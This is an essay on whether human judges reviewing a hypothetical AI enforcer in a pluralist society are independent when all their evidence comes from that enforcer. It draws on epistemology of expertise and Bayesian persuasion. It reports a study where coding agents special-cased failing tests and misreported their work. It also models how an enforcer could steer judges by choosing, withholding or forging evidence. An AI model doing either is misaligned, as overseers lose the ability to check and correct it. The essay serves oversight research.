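# When human judges depend on an AI enforcer's own evidence

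## An AI that enforces, and the humans who judge it

An AI enforcer is an AI system that detects breaches of a set of rules and acts against them. Nobody has yet put one in charge of keeping the peace between communities, but philosophers and AI researchers have described much of the job. As a safeguard, several say that humans should review what the system does and be able to overrule it.

The trouble with this safeguard is that the human judges may get their facts from the enforcer. If the enforcer collected the evidence, decided which parts mattered and wrote the summary, the judges have no independent view of what happened, even though they hold a separate office. Courts that rely on police files and company boards that rely on managers' accounts have a milder version of this problem. An AI enforcer could make it much worse, because a single system might handle every step between the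 event and the judge, with far more material than any human could check.

### Many communities under a few rules

In the last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a central work of libertarian philosophy, Robert Nozick considers what society would be best for people who disagree about how to live. He lists people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Yogi Berra, Moses and Emma Goldman, and finds it incredible that one kind of society would be best for them all. He concludes that utopia is "a framework for utopias", with many communities that each have their own way of life. People could join any community that would admit them and leave when they wished, and nobody could impose a vision of the good life on everyone else.

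Nozick also has an argument for people who think that one best society exists. Human beings are too complicated for anyone to design it in advance, so it is safer to let people try many communities and abandon the bad ones. He calls this process of weeding out failures a filter device. It stops working if people cannot leave, which is why the right to leave is so important in his scheme.

A short list of rules like this, which otherwise leaves communities to live by their own values, is called a pluralist framework. How short the list should be is open to dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick held in later work that a society may compel people to respect only a basic layer of negative rights (rights against interference).

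Forty years after Nozick's book, the blogger Scott Alexander turned much the same idea into a story in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (Slate Star Codex, 2014). A wizard reveals an unsettled archipelago and gives a ship to any group of like-minded people who want to found a colony. Conservative Christians start one, and so do people who want to lose weight in a place without open boxes of donuts. A united government, UniGov, oversees the colonies and stops them from invading one another, ruining one another's climate or broadcasting unwanted media at one another. Above all, it protects anyone who wants to leave. A resident can walk into a UniGov embassy and get a free ticket out, and every child takes a class about the other communities. If a colony uses even slight coercion to keep someone, UniGov "burns their city and salts their field".

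That last line is a joke, but the gap is real. Alexander's story has embassies, an army and taxes, but no court to decide whether the coercion took place. That decision matters because the trigger is very sensitive and the penalty is total.

Nozick sees that someone must enforce the rules. In his original thought experiment, people leave a community by imagining a better one, and no police are necessary. In the actual world, communities come into conflict, moving costs money, and some communities will try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. He therefore allows for a central authority that would prevent invasions, settle conflicts that the communities cannot settle peacefully, and enforce the individual's right to leave. The same authority would both enforce the rules and judge disputes. Nozick calls the problem of controlling such an authority difficult and important, but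 leaves it aside because he has "nothing special to add" to the literature on federations and checks and balances.

He also describes some of the messy cases that could arise. One person wants to leave after the community has paid for their education, on the explicit agreement that they would use their skills at home. Another would be abandoning family obligations. A third is running from a punishment. The fact that a community stopped these people from leaving would not by itself settle whether it had wronged them. The fact that nobody ever leaves a community would not settle the question either, since its members might be trapped or might just like living there. Alexander points out that Americans are free to move to another state with laws they prefer, but very few do, because they have homes, friends and jobs.

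These ideas have come back with the prospect of very capable AI. Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, writes that Nozick's vision is arguably the closest thing to a consensus, among people who work on AI alignment and in neighbouring circles, about what a good society would look like after artificial general intelligence. The philosopher William MacAskill's "viatopia", introduced in Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, similarly avoids aiming at one ideal end state. Ramsahoye also notes that an illiberal regime could abuse the principle of non-interference to lock its own members in, perhaps behind digital borders that AI polices. In that case, Ramsahoye would allow targeted, non-violent intervention from outside.

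### Why the enforcer might be an AI

One reason is speed. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), a paper on markets where AI agents trade with one another, proposes three layers of oversight because such agents could do harm faster than people could notice it. Automated overseers watch the market in real time, enforce the basic rules and flag anomalies. Automated adjudicators take up the flagged cases and can freeze an account or a transaction while they gather data for review. Human experts see only the most complex, novel or high-stakes cases. This is a sensible use of scarce human attention, but it means that experts review cases on which one AI system has already acted, using data that another has gathered.

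A second attraction is neutrality, which is perhaps more important in a pluralist framework. Alexander argues that peace between rival creeds depends on a principle that does not look like one philosophy being used to judge the others. A colony of conservative Christians may not accept a human inspector from the atheist colony next door, but an AI might seem to belong to neither. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* raises the possibility that AI verification systems could monitor compliance with agreements "reliably and impartially". So far this is a hope, and the communities being monitored would have good reason to ask who developed the AI and whose data it was trained on.

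It is also possible that nobody will make a deliberate choice. The essay *freeing thucydides*, which discusses deals that AIs might broker between rival powers, predicts that leaders will come to trust AI systems with critical military and economic functions, and suggests that the same systems may end up negotiating and enforcing the agreements. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* predicts that governments will use frontier AI in surveillance and punitive law enforcement, where existing checks are weak. It warns that as AI replaces officials, nobody will remain to refuse an unlawful order. Replacing officials would also remove witnesses who were at the scene and could contradict the agency's report.

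### Why humans would review its actions

An old legal maxim holds that nobody should be the judge in their own case. The usual worry is self-interest, but the maxim makes sense for an AI system even if it has no interests to protect. If an AI enforcer mistook a closed gate for evidence of captivity and acted on that mistake, it would probably make the same mistake again when asked whether it had acted properly.

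Separation of functions applies the maxim to institutions by having one body investigate and act, and a different one decide whether the action was proper. Unlike the separation of powers, which divides a whole government into branches, it can operate inside a single agency. In American federal agencies, for instance, staff who investigate or prosecute a case generally may not help decide it.

AI companies already face complaints about a missing separation of powers. In The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, Andy Hall objected to the "constitution" that Anthropic wrote to guide its model Claude, complaining that the company "writes it, interprets it, enforces it, and can rewrite it tomorrow". Hall was criticizing a company, not an AI enforcer, but both would have the same defect, because no outsider would have the standing to find that the enforcer broke its own rules.

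In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026), who work at a blockchain foundation, try to build the separation into software. Their system is an economy of AI agents with different owners. The agents write the rules as programs on a public blockchain, ordinary software carries out the rules, and humans adjudicate. The adjudicators see an audit trail and the voting record, but they cannot command the agents or the software. The software has to commit its audit trail before any evaluation begins, so that nobody can invent one afterwards.

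Even with this careful design, the humans can't see everything. The blockchain records which services ran and how they were connected, but each service's inner workings stay hidden. The system also relies on permanent AI clerks, one of which inspects processes and prepares briefings on the evidence. Rules limit what the clerks may do and humans can sanction them, but Ruan and Zhang leave to future work a version that requires less trust in them.

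*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) is the most useful treatment of the general problem. Rost imagines an AI system with far more than human ability and authority over one bounded task, such as verifying compliance with a treaty. Humans can suspend or dissolve the role, and must renew it periodically. Accountability, on the scheme Rost adopts, has three parts: outsiders can see what an institution does, make it justify itself, and impose consequences. With a central bank, one part can be weak while the others hold. The bank may be opaque about its reasoning and still have to testify before legislators, who have their own economists and can tell whether inflation is on target. Rost argues that with a vastly more capable AI all three parts would weaken together, because each depends on overseers who can evaluate the system independently.

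Rost worries mainly about reasoning too complex for humans to follow. But overseers can lose their independence long before an AI's reasoning becomes that complex. Even if an enforcer explained itself in plain English, a judge couldn't check its account if no one else had seen what happened.

### The settlement and its two million records

In a hypothetical case, a settlement lives by its own strict code under a pluralist framework. One of the framework's common rules is that members may leave, and an AI enforcer watches for breaches. The enforcer cuts the settlement's outside links, saying that the settlement stopped members from leaving. Three human judges must decide whether the enforcer acted within its mandate. They have a 40-page summary, which the enforcer drew from two million sensor and message records.

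A mistake in either direction would be serious. If the enforcer was right and the judges reverse it, they hand captives back to their captors. If the enforcer was wrong, it has itself isolated an innocent community, which is close to the harm the rule exists to prevent. Cutting the links also makes it harder for the settlement to tell the judges its side.

It would be impractical for the judges to read all the records in even one case. Each page of the summary summarizes 50,000 records, and at ten seconds a record, the whole set would take about 5,500 hours. Three judges who split the work and read for eight hours a day would each need some 230 days.

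So they work from the summary, and a fact from the settlement has to pass through five steps to reach them. At each step it may change or drop out:

1. Sensing. A camera at the main gate films a woman turning back. There is no camera at the jetty, where two families left by boat that morning.
2. Storing. The enforcer keeps the film from the gate. It deletes routine messages after a month, including one in which the woman told her sister that she would rather travel in the spring.
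3. Selecting. From the two million records that remain, the enforcer picks a few hundred as relevant. A notice about flooding on the road outside the gate is not among them.
4. Summarizing. A log entry that reads "turned back at gate" becomes "prevented from leaving" on page 12.
5. Explaining. The judges ask why the gate was shut, and the enforcer answers from the records it kept and selected.

The enforcer performs all of these steps. Each error can occur without intent to deceive, and care at a later step cannot recover what an earlier one lost. Even a faultless summary of the selected records would leave out the flood. Technical safeguards tend to cover only some of the steps. The tamper-proof ledgers that *Virtual Agent Economies* calls for would stop anyone from altering a record after the enforcer had stored it, but they would not make up for the lack of a camera on the jetty.

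The three judges therefore have to take the enforcer's word, because they cannot obtain or assess the evidence themselves. Given this epistemic dependence, a critic could fairly ask whether judge and enforcer are separate in more than name. How far is that criticism right, and can any procedure give the judges a realistic chance of discovering that the enforcer was wrong?

There are four main candidates. A disclosure duty would require the enforcer to hand over all relevant evidence, including evidence against itself. Adversarial presentation would let someone argue the settlement's side before the judges and present evidence for it. Independent fact-finding would use people and instruments outside the enforcer's control, such as an inspector who goes to the gate and talks to the woman. A rival AI auditor, separate from the enforcer, would search the two million records for anything missing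 from the summary.

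## What epistemic dependence is, and when it is harmless

Judges who take an AI enforcer's word are doing something ordinary. Most people believe that smoking causes lung cancer without having read any studies, and they believe a mechanic who says the carburetor needs rebuilding. If this is reasonable, dependence can't be a fault in itself, and a critic has to explain what makes the judges' case different.

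### Hardwig's case for deferring

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) is the classic defence of believing things on another person's word. Hardwig imagines that one person, A, has evidence for a claim, meaning anything that counts towards establishing its truth. Another person, B, has none, but has good reasons to think that A has done the work necessary to find out. Hardwig argues that B can rationally believe the claim on that basis.

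B's reasons are unusual because they are about A rather than the claim. When B learns that A has studied lung cancer for years, this does not strengthen the case against smoking. So a chain of people who each trust the next must end with someone who has evidence for the claim itself.

Even if B tried, B might be unable to carry out the inquiry, tell whether A's evidence is any good, or even understand it. Hardwig, who struggled with freshman calculus, puts himself in this position with relativity. He still thinks his belief in relativity is rational. Otherwise most beliefs in a complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more.

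He then makes the stronger claim that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. People who insisted on checking everything personally would end up with crude, untested beliefs. A layperson could check one expert's view by asking others, but would then depend on those experts too. A layperson can also raise an objection, even a devastating one, but only someone with the relevant expertise can tell whether it is devastating. If the expert rejects it, the layperson may have to accept that it fails "even though it still seems good to him".

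Applied to judges, this would be alarming, because a judge who questioned the enforcer's reading of the evidence would have to let the enforcer decide whether the question was a good one. But Hardwig says laypeople may refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, won't admit a mistake or is covering for colleagues. He adds that such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to the expert's peers, who can test the arguments and will catch a biased colleague anyway. An enforcer whose own conduct is under review closely fits this exception, and it may have no peers who could catch its bias.

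Hardwig's best example is a physics paper with 99 authors. The team went through more than two million pictures from a particle experiment, measured 300,000 interesting events and found 47 of the kind it was looking for. Nobody could have done this alone, and many of the authors would not know where a given number in the paper came from. This is much like an enforcer reducing two million records to a summary. But five groups in different places shared the analysis, and one author expected another team to have a considerably better technique within three years. Readers who trust the paper are therefore relying partly on rivals who would gladly improve on it.

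### Goldman's five checks, tried on an enforcer

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks that laypeople don't have to trust experts blindly. They may lack an expert's reasons for a claim but still have their own reasons to think one expert is more credible than another. He compares them to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror didn't see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. Goldman lists five sources of evidence for judging experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other appraisals of their expertise, their interests, and their track records.

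When two experts debate, a layperson who can't follow the technical premises may still notice that one answers every objection while the other never manages a rebuttal. Goldman counts this as some evidence of superior expertise, though he warns that skilled debaters can seem better informed than they are. If only the AI enforcer holds the evidence, no other expert can debate it, so judges can't use this check. Fluency is a poor sign of knowledge in a human witness and would be a worse one in a language model, which can be just as fluent when it is wrong.

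**Agreement.** Goldman shows with some simple probability theory that extra voices can be worth nothing. Suppose a judge thinks it equally likely that a community did or did not hold someone captive. The enforcer reports captivity in 90% of real cases and in 10% of the others, so its report moves the odds from even to 9 to 1. If an inspector with the same error rates goes to see for herself and agrees, the odds rise to 81 to 1. But a summary that repeats whatever is in the enforcer's log would agree with the log whether it was right or wrong, and the odds would stay at 9 to 1. In general, if X already believes a hypothesis H and Y then agrees, Y's agreement multiplies the odds on H by

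P(Y agrees | X believes H, and H is true) ÷ P(Y agrees | X believes H, and H is false).

When the two probabilities are equal, the result is one and Y has added nothing. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, denies that opinions which depend on one another are always worthless as extra evidence, and thinks Goldman's proof makes an illegitimate assumption. Still, an enforcer's log, summary and answers to questions are a very clear case of evidence that should be counted only once. Agreement from a different AI system would be worth more only to the extent that the two systems made different mistakes.

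Goldman treats credentials such as degrees and professional accreditation as a form of agreement, since established experts award them to people who have mastered the field. An AI enforcer's equivalent would be certification and test results. Good ones would show that it could usually tell a captive from a contented resident, but they would be little help in deciding whether it had a camera in the right place on a particular day.

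Judges can check whether an expert has interests that might bias their account. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug company sponsors. An AI enforcer has no financial stake, but its developer may, and the judges know from the start that the enforcer's own action is in question. Checking for interests therefore gives them a reason to doubt the enforcer's account, but doesn't give them another account to use instead.

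Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence of expertise. Ordinary people can't predict an eclipse a century ahead, but on the day they can see whether the astronomer was right. They can also tell whether a repaired air conditioner is working again. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, gives an example that also fits the enforcer. If new brake pads work, that is evidence that the mechanic can replace brake pads, but not good evidence that the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, when an enforcer cuts off a community, everyone can see that the links are down, but the judges must decide whether it should have cut them. If earlier judges also relied on the enforcer's records, a long run of verdicts in its favour would prove very little.

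Levy accepts that people use these checks but argues that using any of them well takes expertise. An outsider can't easily tell whether scientists in a field agree because of the evidence or because they defer to one another too much, and both sides of the dispute over climate change can produce people with impressive credentials. So laypeople mostly extend their existing trust to new sources. If he is right, judges who begin by trusting the enforcer will probably conclude that it passes the checks. His objection is strongest on technical matters and weaker on questions people can ask without training, such as whether a witness was in the room.

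### Brewer's coin

The legal scholar Scott Brewer reached a harsher conclusion in a 1998 article on scientific testimony, which Dillon (2018) sets out and partly defends in *Expertise on Trial*. Brewer thinks that when judges and jurors without scientific training choose between scientific experts, they do something similar to a court that flips a coin to decide whether a traffic light was red or green. Nobody would accept that court's verdict, even if the coin happened to be right.

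Nonexperts can't assess the science, so they have to rely on indirect signs of which expert is right. They may catch an expert in a contradiction, but most errors of reasoning in, say, a statistical argument are too subtle for them to notice. They may go by the expert's manner, which has no particular connection with being right. Or they may go by credentials, but then who vouches for the people who award them? The two sides' experts are also often about equally distinguished. In Brewer's view, the resulting choice is arbitrary, and a legitimate decision can't rest on arbitrary fact-finding. He calls this requirement "intellectual due process".

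Hardwig comes close to Brewer on this point. He concedes that when experts disagree and ranking them doesn't settle the matter, a layperson must either suspend belief or believe something on a basis that isn't rational. A court can't suspend belief indefinitely, because it has to give a verdict.

Brewer's solution is for one person to have both legal authority and scientific expertise. Dillon objects that a general court would need judges who were experts in every science that came before it. He would instead give courts a permanent staff of scientists with real power over technical questions, including whether an expert's methods are sound enough for the trial.

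Ward (2016), in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, is less pessimistic about ordinary judges and jurors. Under what he calls strong deference, people adopt the expert's belief and degree of confidence. Under weak deference, they treat the expert's opinion as one more piece of evidence and give it as much weight as their reasons for trusting the expert justify. Ward thinks only weak deference is appropriate in court.

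An English murder case, *R v Dallagher*, shows why. A witness with a new method of identifying people by their ear prints told the jury he was "absolutely convinced" that the defendant's ear had left a mark on the victim's window. The trial judge told the jurors that they could convict on this evidence alone if they were sure it was correct. But nobody had properly tested the method, so the jurors seem to have had no good way to be sure. The Court of Appeal ordered a retrial, and prosecutors dropped the charges when the DNA in the mark turned out not to be Dallagher's.

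### Being unable to read the evidence, and never seeing it

Ward describes an older Scottish case, *Davie v Edinburgh Corporation*, in which a homeowner said that blasting for a new sewer had damaged his bungalow. An engineer for the defence applied a formula from a published study and testified that the house was too far away to have been damaged. The judge couldn't have worked out the formula himself, but he knew that the cracks had appeared at the time of the blasting. He also learned that there had apparently been only one relevant experiment, on a building that was probably sturdier than Davie's. He found for Davie. On appeal, Lord Cooper agreed and held that experts must give the court the means to test their conclusions.

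The judge in *Davie* depended on the engineer for skill. He had the evidence in front of him but needed help to interpret it. Such help can come from a patient explanation, a second expert or one of Dillon's staff scientists. A judge who depends on someone for access never sees the evidence at all. Being both judge and scientist would not help her, because even with a doctorate in physics she could not know what the readings were unless someone showed them to her.

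*R v T*, an English case about a shoeprint, depended partly on access to the data behind an expert's evidence. The expert gave the jury his estimate of how strongly the print supported the claim that the defendant's shoe had made it. He based it on a database of other people's shoes. The defence lawyers didn't know which database he had used, and couldn't have worked it out with better statistics, so they mistakenly cross-examined him with different figures that were considerably worse for their client than his.

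In a thought experiment that Goldman uses for another purpose, a driver sits in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. The driver can reasonably believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. He needs no expertise to discover this, but he does need to be able to look for himself, which judges can't do when they depend on an enforcer for access to the evidence.

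Having too many records to read falls between the two. Judges with two million records and no time to read them all are much better off than judges with only a summary. If one record in a hundred contradicted the summary, a judge who opened 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. At ten seconds a record, this would take less than an hour. But she would probably miss a single decisive message, and would certainly miss one that the enforcer had deleted.

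### Experts with a stake

Depending on an expert who cares about the answer is different from depending on a neutral one. Guerrero (2021), in *The Interested Expert Problem and the Epistemology of Juries*, defines interested experts as people who know far more than most about a question and also have distinctive values or preferences about it, which others may not share. One of his examples is a lung doctor who, after years of treating cancer patients, campaigns for stricter rules on cigarettes. A court would want her knowledge, but her commitment might affect which evidence she notices and how she presents it.

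Her interests need not be selfish. Guerrero distinguishes narrow interests, such as money for oneself or one's family, from broad ones, which concern what would be good for other people, and he focuses mostly on the broad ones. An AI enforcer could have something like a broad interest. If its developers trained it to protect people's right to leave, it might be more likely than a neutral observer to conclude that people are being held captive, whether or not it has real values. Guerrero thinks the problem is worst when everyone with the relevant expertise has interests that favor the same conclusion. If there is only one enforcer, it may be the only one with that expertise.

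Unlike the lung doctor, the enforcer is a party to the case. The judges are deciding whether it acted properly, and it is their main witness. Courts have long distrusted experts who work for one of the parties. *Trials & tribulations* (Haack, 2003) quotes the US Supreme Court's complaint in 1858 that opposite expert opinions were available "in any amount". But opposite opinions at least show a judge that there is something to argue about, which a judge who hears only the enforcer may not realize.

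How much this dependence matters is determined by what the judges will do with the answer. Guerrero argues that when a state imprisons someone or takes a child from its parents, its action is permissible only if certain facts are true, and the person has a moral right to a good process for finding out whether they are. A community that an enforcer has cut off seems entitled to at least as much. In everyday life, dependence usually does little harm because the person giving the information has nothing to gain by misleading anyone and somebody else could check it. A driver, for example, can have a mechanic's diagnosis checked at another garage.

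### Automation bias, opacity and capture

Dependence is easy to confuse with other problems that need different remedies. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when better evidence is at hand. For example, a pharmacist approves the drug that the software suggests, although the chart open beside her lists the patient's allergy to it. She could have caught the error by reading the chart, but even a careful judge who depends on an enforcer for access to evidence may have nothing else to check.

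Opacity means that people can't tell how a system reached its result. The developers of a face-matching program may be unable to explain why it picked a suspect out of a crowd, but the judge can still compare the two photographs. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, points out that opacity causes trouble in science, where collaborators are supposed to trust, and not merely rely on, one another. On the widely held view she describes, trust is possible only between agents who are accountable for what they do. *Experts or Authorities* argues that AI systems can't be genuine experts because they lack understanding. Even if both points are right, judges can depend on an enforcer that is neither trustworthy in this sense nor an expert. Hardwig would believe a service station attendant who told him his oil was fine, but he wouldn't call the attendant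 an expert.

Regulatory capture happens when an overseer comes to serve the people it oversees. Dillon mentions the complaint that specialist courts are especially prone to it. A patent court that hears from the same companies year after year might come to share their views, even with all the evidence in front of it. Epistemic dependence is different, because even a judge who disliked the enforcer would have to work from its records.

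### A thermometer, a coroner and a diary

Suppose a judge must decide whether a warehouse kept its meat too warm last summer, and a thermometer is her only way of knowing the temperature. She depends on it completely, but nobody minds, because the thermometer has no stake in the case and an inspector can check whether it reads zero in ice water. The case is harder to classify if the warehouse owned the only thermometer and hung it next to the cooling fan. The reading could then be accurate to a tenth of a degree and still be misleading. An enforcer's cameras could mislead in the same way, depending on where the enforcer puts them.

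Depending on a coroner is a harder case. Haack begins her article with an exchange from George Eliot's *Middlemarch* about whether a coroner needs legal training to judge evidence. A judge at a later trial lacks the medical training to interpret the state of the dead person's lungs, and if the family has cremated the body she will never see them, so she depends on the coroner for both skill and access. This is usually acceptable because the coroner has no stake in who is guilty, and a second pathologist can examine the photographs and tissue samples and disagree. In many Californian counties, however, the sheriff is also the coroner. If a prisoner dies in the sheriff's own jail, the office has the same equipment as in any other case, but it is reporting on itself.

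The accused's own diary can be excellent evidence, even though it sounds like the worst of the three sources because it is a party's account of his own conduct. If he wrote on the night of the theft that he had taken the money, the entry is persuasive because he had no obvious reason to make it up. An entry that puts him at home all evening is much weaker evidence, but the judge can compare it with his train ticket and ask the neighbours. The diary would lose most of its value if he could choose which pages to hand over and also held the only copies of the ticket and the neighbours' statements. An enforcer that selects the record for its own review can likewise choose what to disclose and hold the only copies of the evidence needed to check it.

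## The argument that the separation is only nominal

A critic who thinks that the settlement's three judges are independent in name only could set out the case in four premises:

1. Whether the enforcer kept to its mandate depends on facts, such as whether anybody stopped the woman at the gate.
2. Those facts reach the judges only through the enforcer.
3. Whatever would make the enforcer act wrongly would also tend to distort its evidence. If it mistakes a flooded road for a locked gate, it will cut off the settlement and then report a locked gate.
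4. The judges cannot detect the distortion from the record, meaning all the data, logs, testimony and summaries in front of them.

If all four are true, the judges' verdict on any matter of fact will follow the enforcer's view, because they will never learn when they should use their power to overrule the enforcer.

Economists have a vocabulary for this. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a board that they barely control, the board may follow the top executives, and the executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss can always overrule her subordinate, but each of them has to make an effort to find out which projects are any good. If she finds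 out, she chooses the project she likes best. If she doesn't, she approves whatever he suggests, because a project that she picked blindly might be much worse. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, she can expect to gain

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

where E is the chance that she is informed, e is the chance that he is, B is the value to her of her favourite project, and α is the fraction of that value she gets on average from his favourite. The second half of the formula is the rubber stamp. If she has a 10% chance of being informed and he has a 90% chance, she makes her own choice 10% of the time and he gets his way 81% of the time, although she has given up none of her formal power.

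The boss in this model approves because that is her best choice given what she knows, not because she is lazy or timid. Judges who review an enforcer are in much the same position.

### How much a favourable record tells the judges

Suppose the judges start out 80% confident that the enforcer acted lawfully, perhaps because it usually does. They then receive a favourable record, one that supports what it did. Such a record appears in 98% of the cases where the enforcer acted lawfully. It also appears in 95% of the cases where it didn't, because its mistakes carry over into its evidence. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it acted lawfully is now

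(0.80 × 0.98) ÷ (0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.95) = 0.784 ÷ 0.974 ≈ 0.805.

After 40 pages of evidence, the judges are half a percentage point more confident than they were before they opened the file.

Even an unfavourable record would hardly help the judges. In 1,000 cases, 800 actions are lawful and 200 are not. The judges see 26 unfavourable records, 16 of them about lawful actions and 10 about unlawful ones. So when a record is unfavourable, there is still a 62% chance that the enforcer acted lawfully, and judges who go by the balance of probabilities will uphold the action. They therefore uphold all 1,000 actions, including the 200 unlawful ones. If they instead reversed every action with an unfavourable record, they would catch 10 of the 200 unlawful actions and wrongly reverse 16 lawful ones.

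The 98% figure means little unless it is compared with the 95%. If favourable records followed only 20% of unlawful actions, rather than 95%, an action with an unfavourable record would have a 9% chance of being lawful, and the judges would catch 160 of the 200 unlawful actions.

An experiment on coding agents offers a rough comparison for these rates, which nobody can measure for an enforcer that doesn't exist. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (Ozer, Demir and Akbas, 2026) describes how 44 versions of AI models handled simple programming tasks, each with five automatic tests. In each task, one test contradicted the written instructions. For example, one task asked for a function that recognizes palindromes, but a test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". An honest agent had to leave that test failing and tell the user why. The agents cheated in 64%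 of the runs, usually by adding a special case to get past the test.

Their final reports mentioned the conflict in about 83% of honest runs and 51% of cheating ones. A report that mentions the conflict is therefore about 1.6 times as likely after honest work as after cheating, which is much better than the ratio of 1.03 in the judges' case. But a judge who started out 80% confident that the work was honest would reach the same verdict either way, because her confidence would rise only to 87% if the report mentioned the conflict and fall only to 58% if it didn't. The tasks were also tiny, and any programmer could spot the conflict in a minute.

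### Steering judges with true evidence

The evidence in that calculation was bad, but *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that someone who controls an inquiry can steer a perfectly rational judge even if every result is true and the judge knows how the inquiry was designed. Its example is a prosecutor who wants convictions. He chooses whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run, but the law requires him to report whatever he finds.

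The same numbers work for an enforcer. The judges start out thinking there is a 30% chance that its action was lawful, and they will uphold it if the chance reaches 50%. Without any evidence, they would uphold nothing. An inquiry that always found the truth would lead them to uphold 30% of the enforcer's actions. The enforcer can get more of its actions upheld with an inquiry that clears every lawful action and some unlawful ones. In the settlement's case, it might search the film from the gate for anyone who turned back. It will find someone if the settlement is holding people, but even if the settlement isn't, it may find someone who turned back because of a flood or a change of plan.

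Let x be the chance that the inquiry clears an unlawful action. After a favourable result, the probability that the action was lawful is

0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7x).

This is at least 0.5 as long as 0.7x is no more than 0.3, so the enforcer can make x as high as 3/7. The judges then uphold

0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6,

or 60% of its actions. Out of 100, they uphold all 30 lawful ones and 30 of the 70 unlawful ones. They know that half of the actions they uphold are unlawful, but each favourable result leaves them at exactly even odds, so they have no reason to decide differently.

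The inquiry also doesn't make the judges more accurate. If they had reversed every case without it, they would have been right in 70 out of 100. With it, they are right in all 40 cases they reverse and 30 of the 60 they uphold, which is also 70.

More generally, if the judges start at probability p and uphold at a higher threshold t, the enforcer can get them to uphold a share p/t of its actions. If they start above the threshold, as they did at 80%, it doesn't need to persuade them. Its best record would then give them no information, and the record in the earlier calculation gave them almost none.

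The result assumes that the judges know how the enforcer designed the inquiry, that the enforcer cannot hide or forge the findings, and that the judges have no other source of evidence. It also assumes that the enforcer wants them to uphold its action whether or not it was lawful. An AI system could meet this last assumption without literally wanting anything. It would be enough if its developers had trained it on a score that went up whenever judges upheld its actions, since training would then favour whatever kinds of inquiry led judges to do so. If the developers rewarded it for correct verdicts instead, it would do best with the most accurate inquiry available.

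If the judges don't know which inquiries the enforcer ran, it could search the film, the messages and the boat records, and disclose only the search that came out well. The judges' suspicion does not necessarily make this pointless. Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, prove that a sender who can secretly run several tests and withhold results may do just as well as one who has to show everything. A sender with a fixed goal does just as well if it can always run at least one test and cannot forge the results.

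It does this with a somewhat better test. Suppose that after each inquiry the enforcer has an even chance of being able to run another, and that each inquiry clears an unlawful action 3 times in 11. A favourable result from a single inquiry would put the chance of lawfulness at 61%. The judges suspect that the enforcer ran other inquiries, so they lower this to 50%, but they still uphold 60% of its actions.

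Judges may also know only the totals, for example that 60% of inquiries last year came out in the enforcer's favour. *Credible Persuasion* (2022) points out that whoever supplies the evidence can then switch to a different test without anyone noticing, as long as the overall mix of results stays the same. An enforcer that cared only about the number of actions upheld would gain nothing from this, but one that cared most about covering up its worst mistakes could give those the favourable results and let some lawful actions fail instead.

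Forgery is different because too much of it backfires. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies a sender who announces how a report will work and then, with some probability, can replace the report's message. Under this model, the enforcer could forge up to 3/7 of its results and still get the judges to uphold 60% of its actions, as long as its genuine inquiries became strict enough to make up for the forgeries. If it forged more than 3/7, the judges would no longer believe a favourable result and would reverse all its actions.

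Some distrust can help the audience. In Lipnowski and colleagues' example, a head of state commissions a central bank report to attract investment from a firm. When the probability that the bank resists political pressure falls from 1 to 2/3, the leader has to commission a more revealing report, and the firm's average profit rises from 1/4 to 1/3. But if the settlement's judges completely distrusted the enforcer's evidence, they would reverse the 30 lawful actions along with the 70 unlawful ones. They still wouldn't be independent, because their verdicts would depend on the facts no more than if they had upheld everything.

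Real people are less calculating than the theory assumes. In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021) had volunteers play both roles in laboratory games, including a version of the prosecutor example. On average, the volunteers responded to rule changes in the direction the theory predicts. But some senders did not use their power to fix the design of the evidence in advance. Senders also revealed more than was in their interest when the rules let them conceal facts but not misreport them, so a ban on false statements helped more in practice than in theory. These results are mildly encouraging about human enforcers, but an AI system that had handled thousands of cases might use the advantage that these senders missed.

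### When the dispute is about the law

The critic's opening premise is too broad, since some disputes are purely legal. One of Nozick's cases, for example, raises the question of whether the right to leave overrides a promise to work at home in return for an education. If everyone agrees on what happened, judges can decide this without relying on the enforcer's word, and they are free to rule against the enforcer.

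The critic should concede this, but it helps less than it seems to, because somebody has to notice the fact that raises the legal question. A court is a good place to decide whether closing a flooded road counts as preventing people from leaving, but the settlement's judges will never ask that question if the flood notice isn't among the few hundred records that the enforcer selected.

The judges' control over the law still gives them some leverage over the facts, because they can decide how sure they need to be. If they insisted on 90% in the prosecutor example, they would uphold only a third of the enforcer's actions, all 30 of the lawful ones and about 3 of the others. They would be right about 97 times in 100 instead of 70, because the enforcer would need a better inquiry to get any action upheld. Kamenica and Gentzkow say in a footnote that, in the extreme case, a receiver who could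 commit to choosing the sender's worst outcome whenever any doubt remained could force full disclosure.

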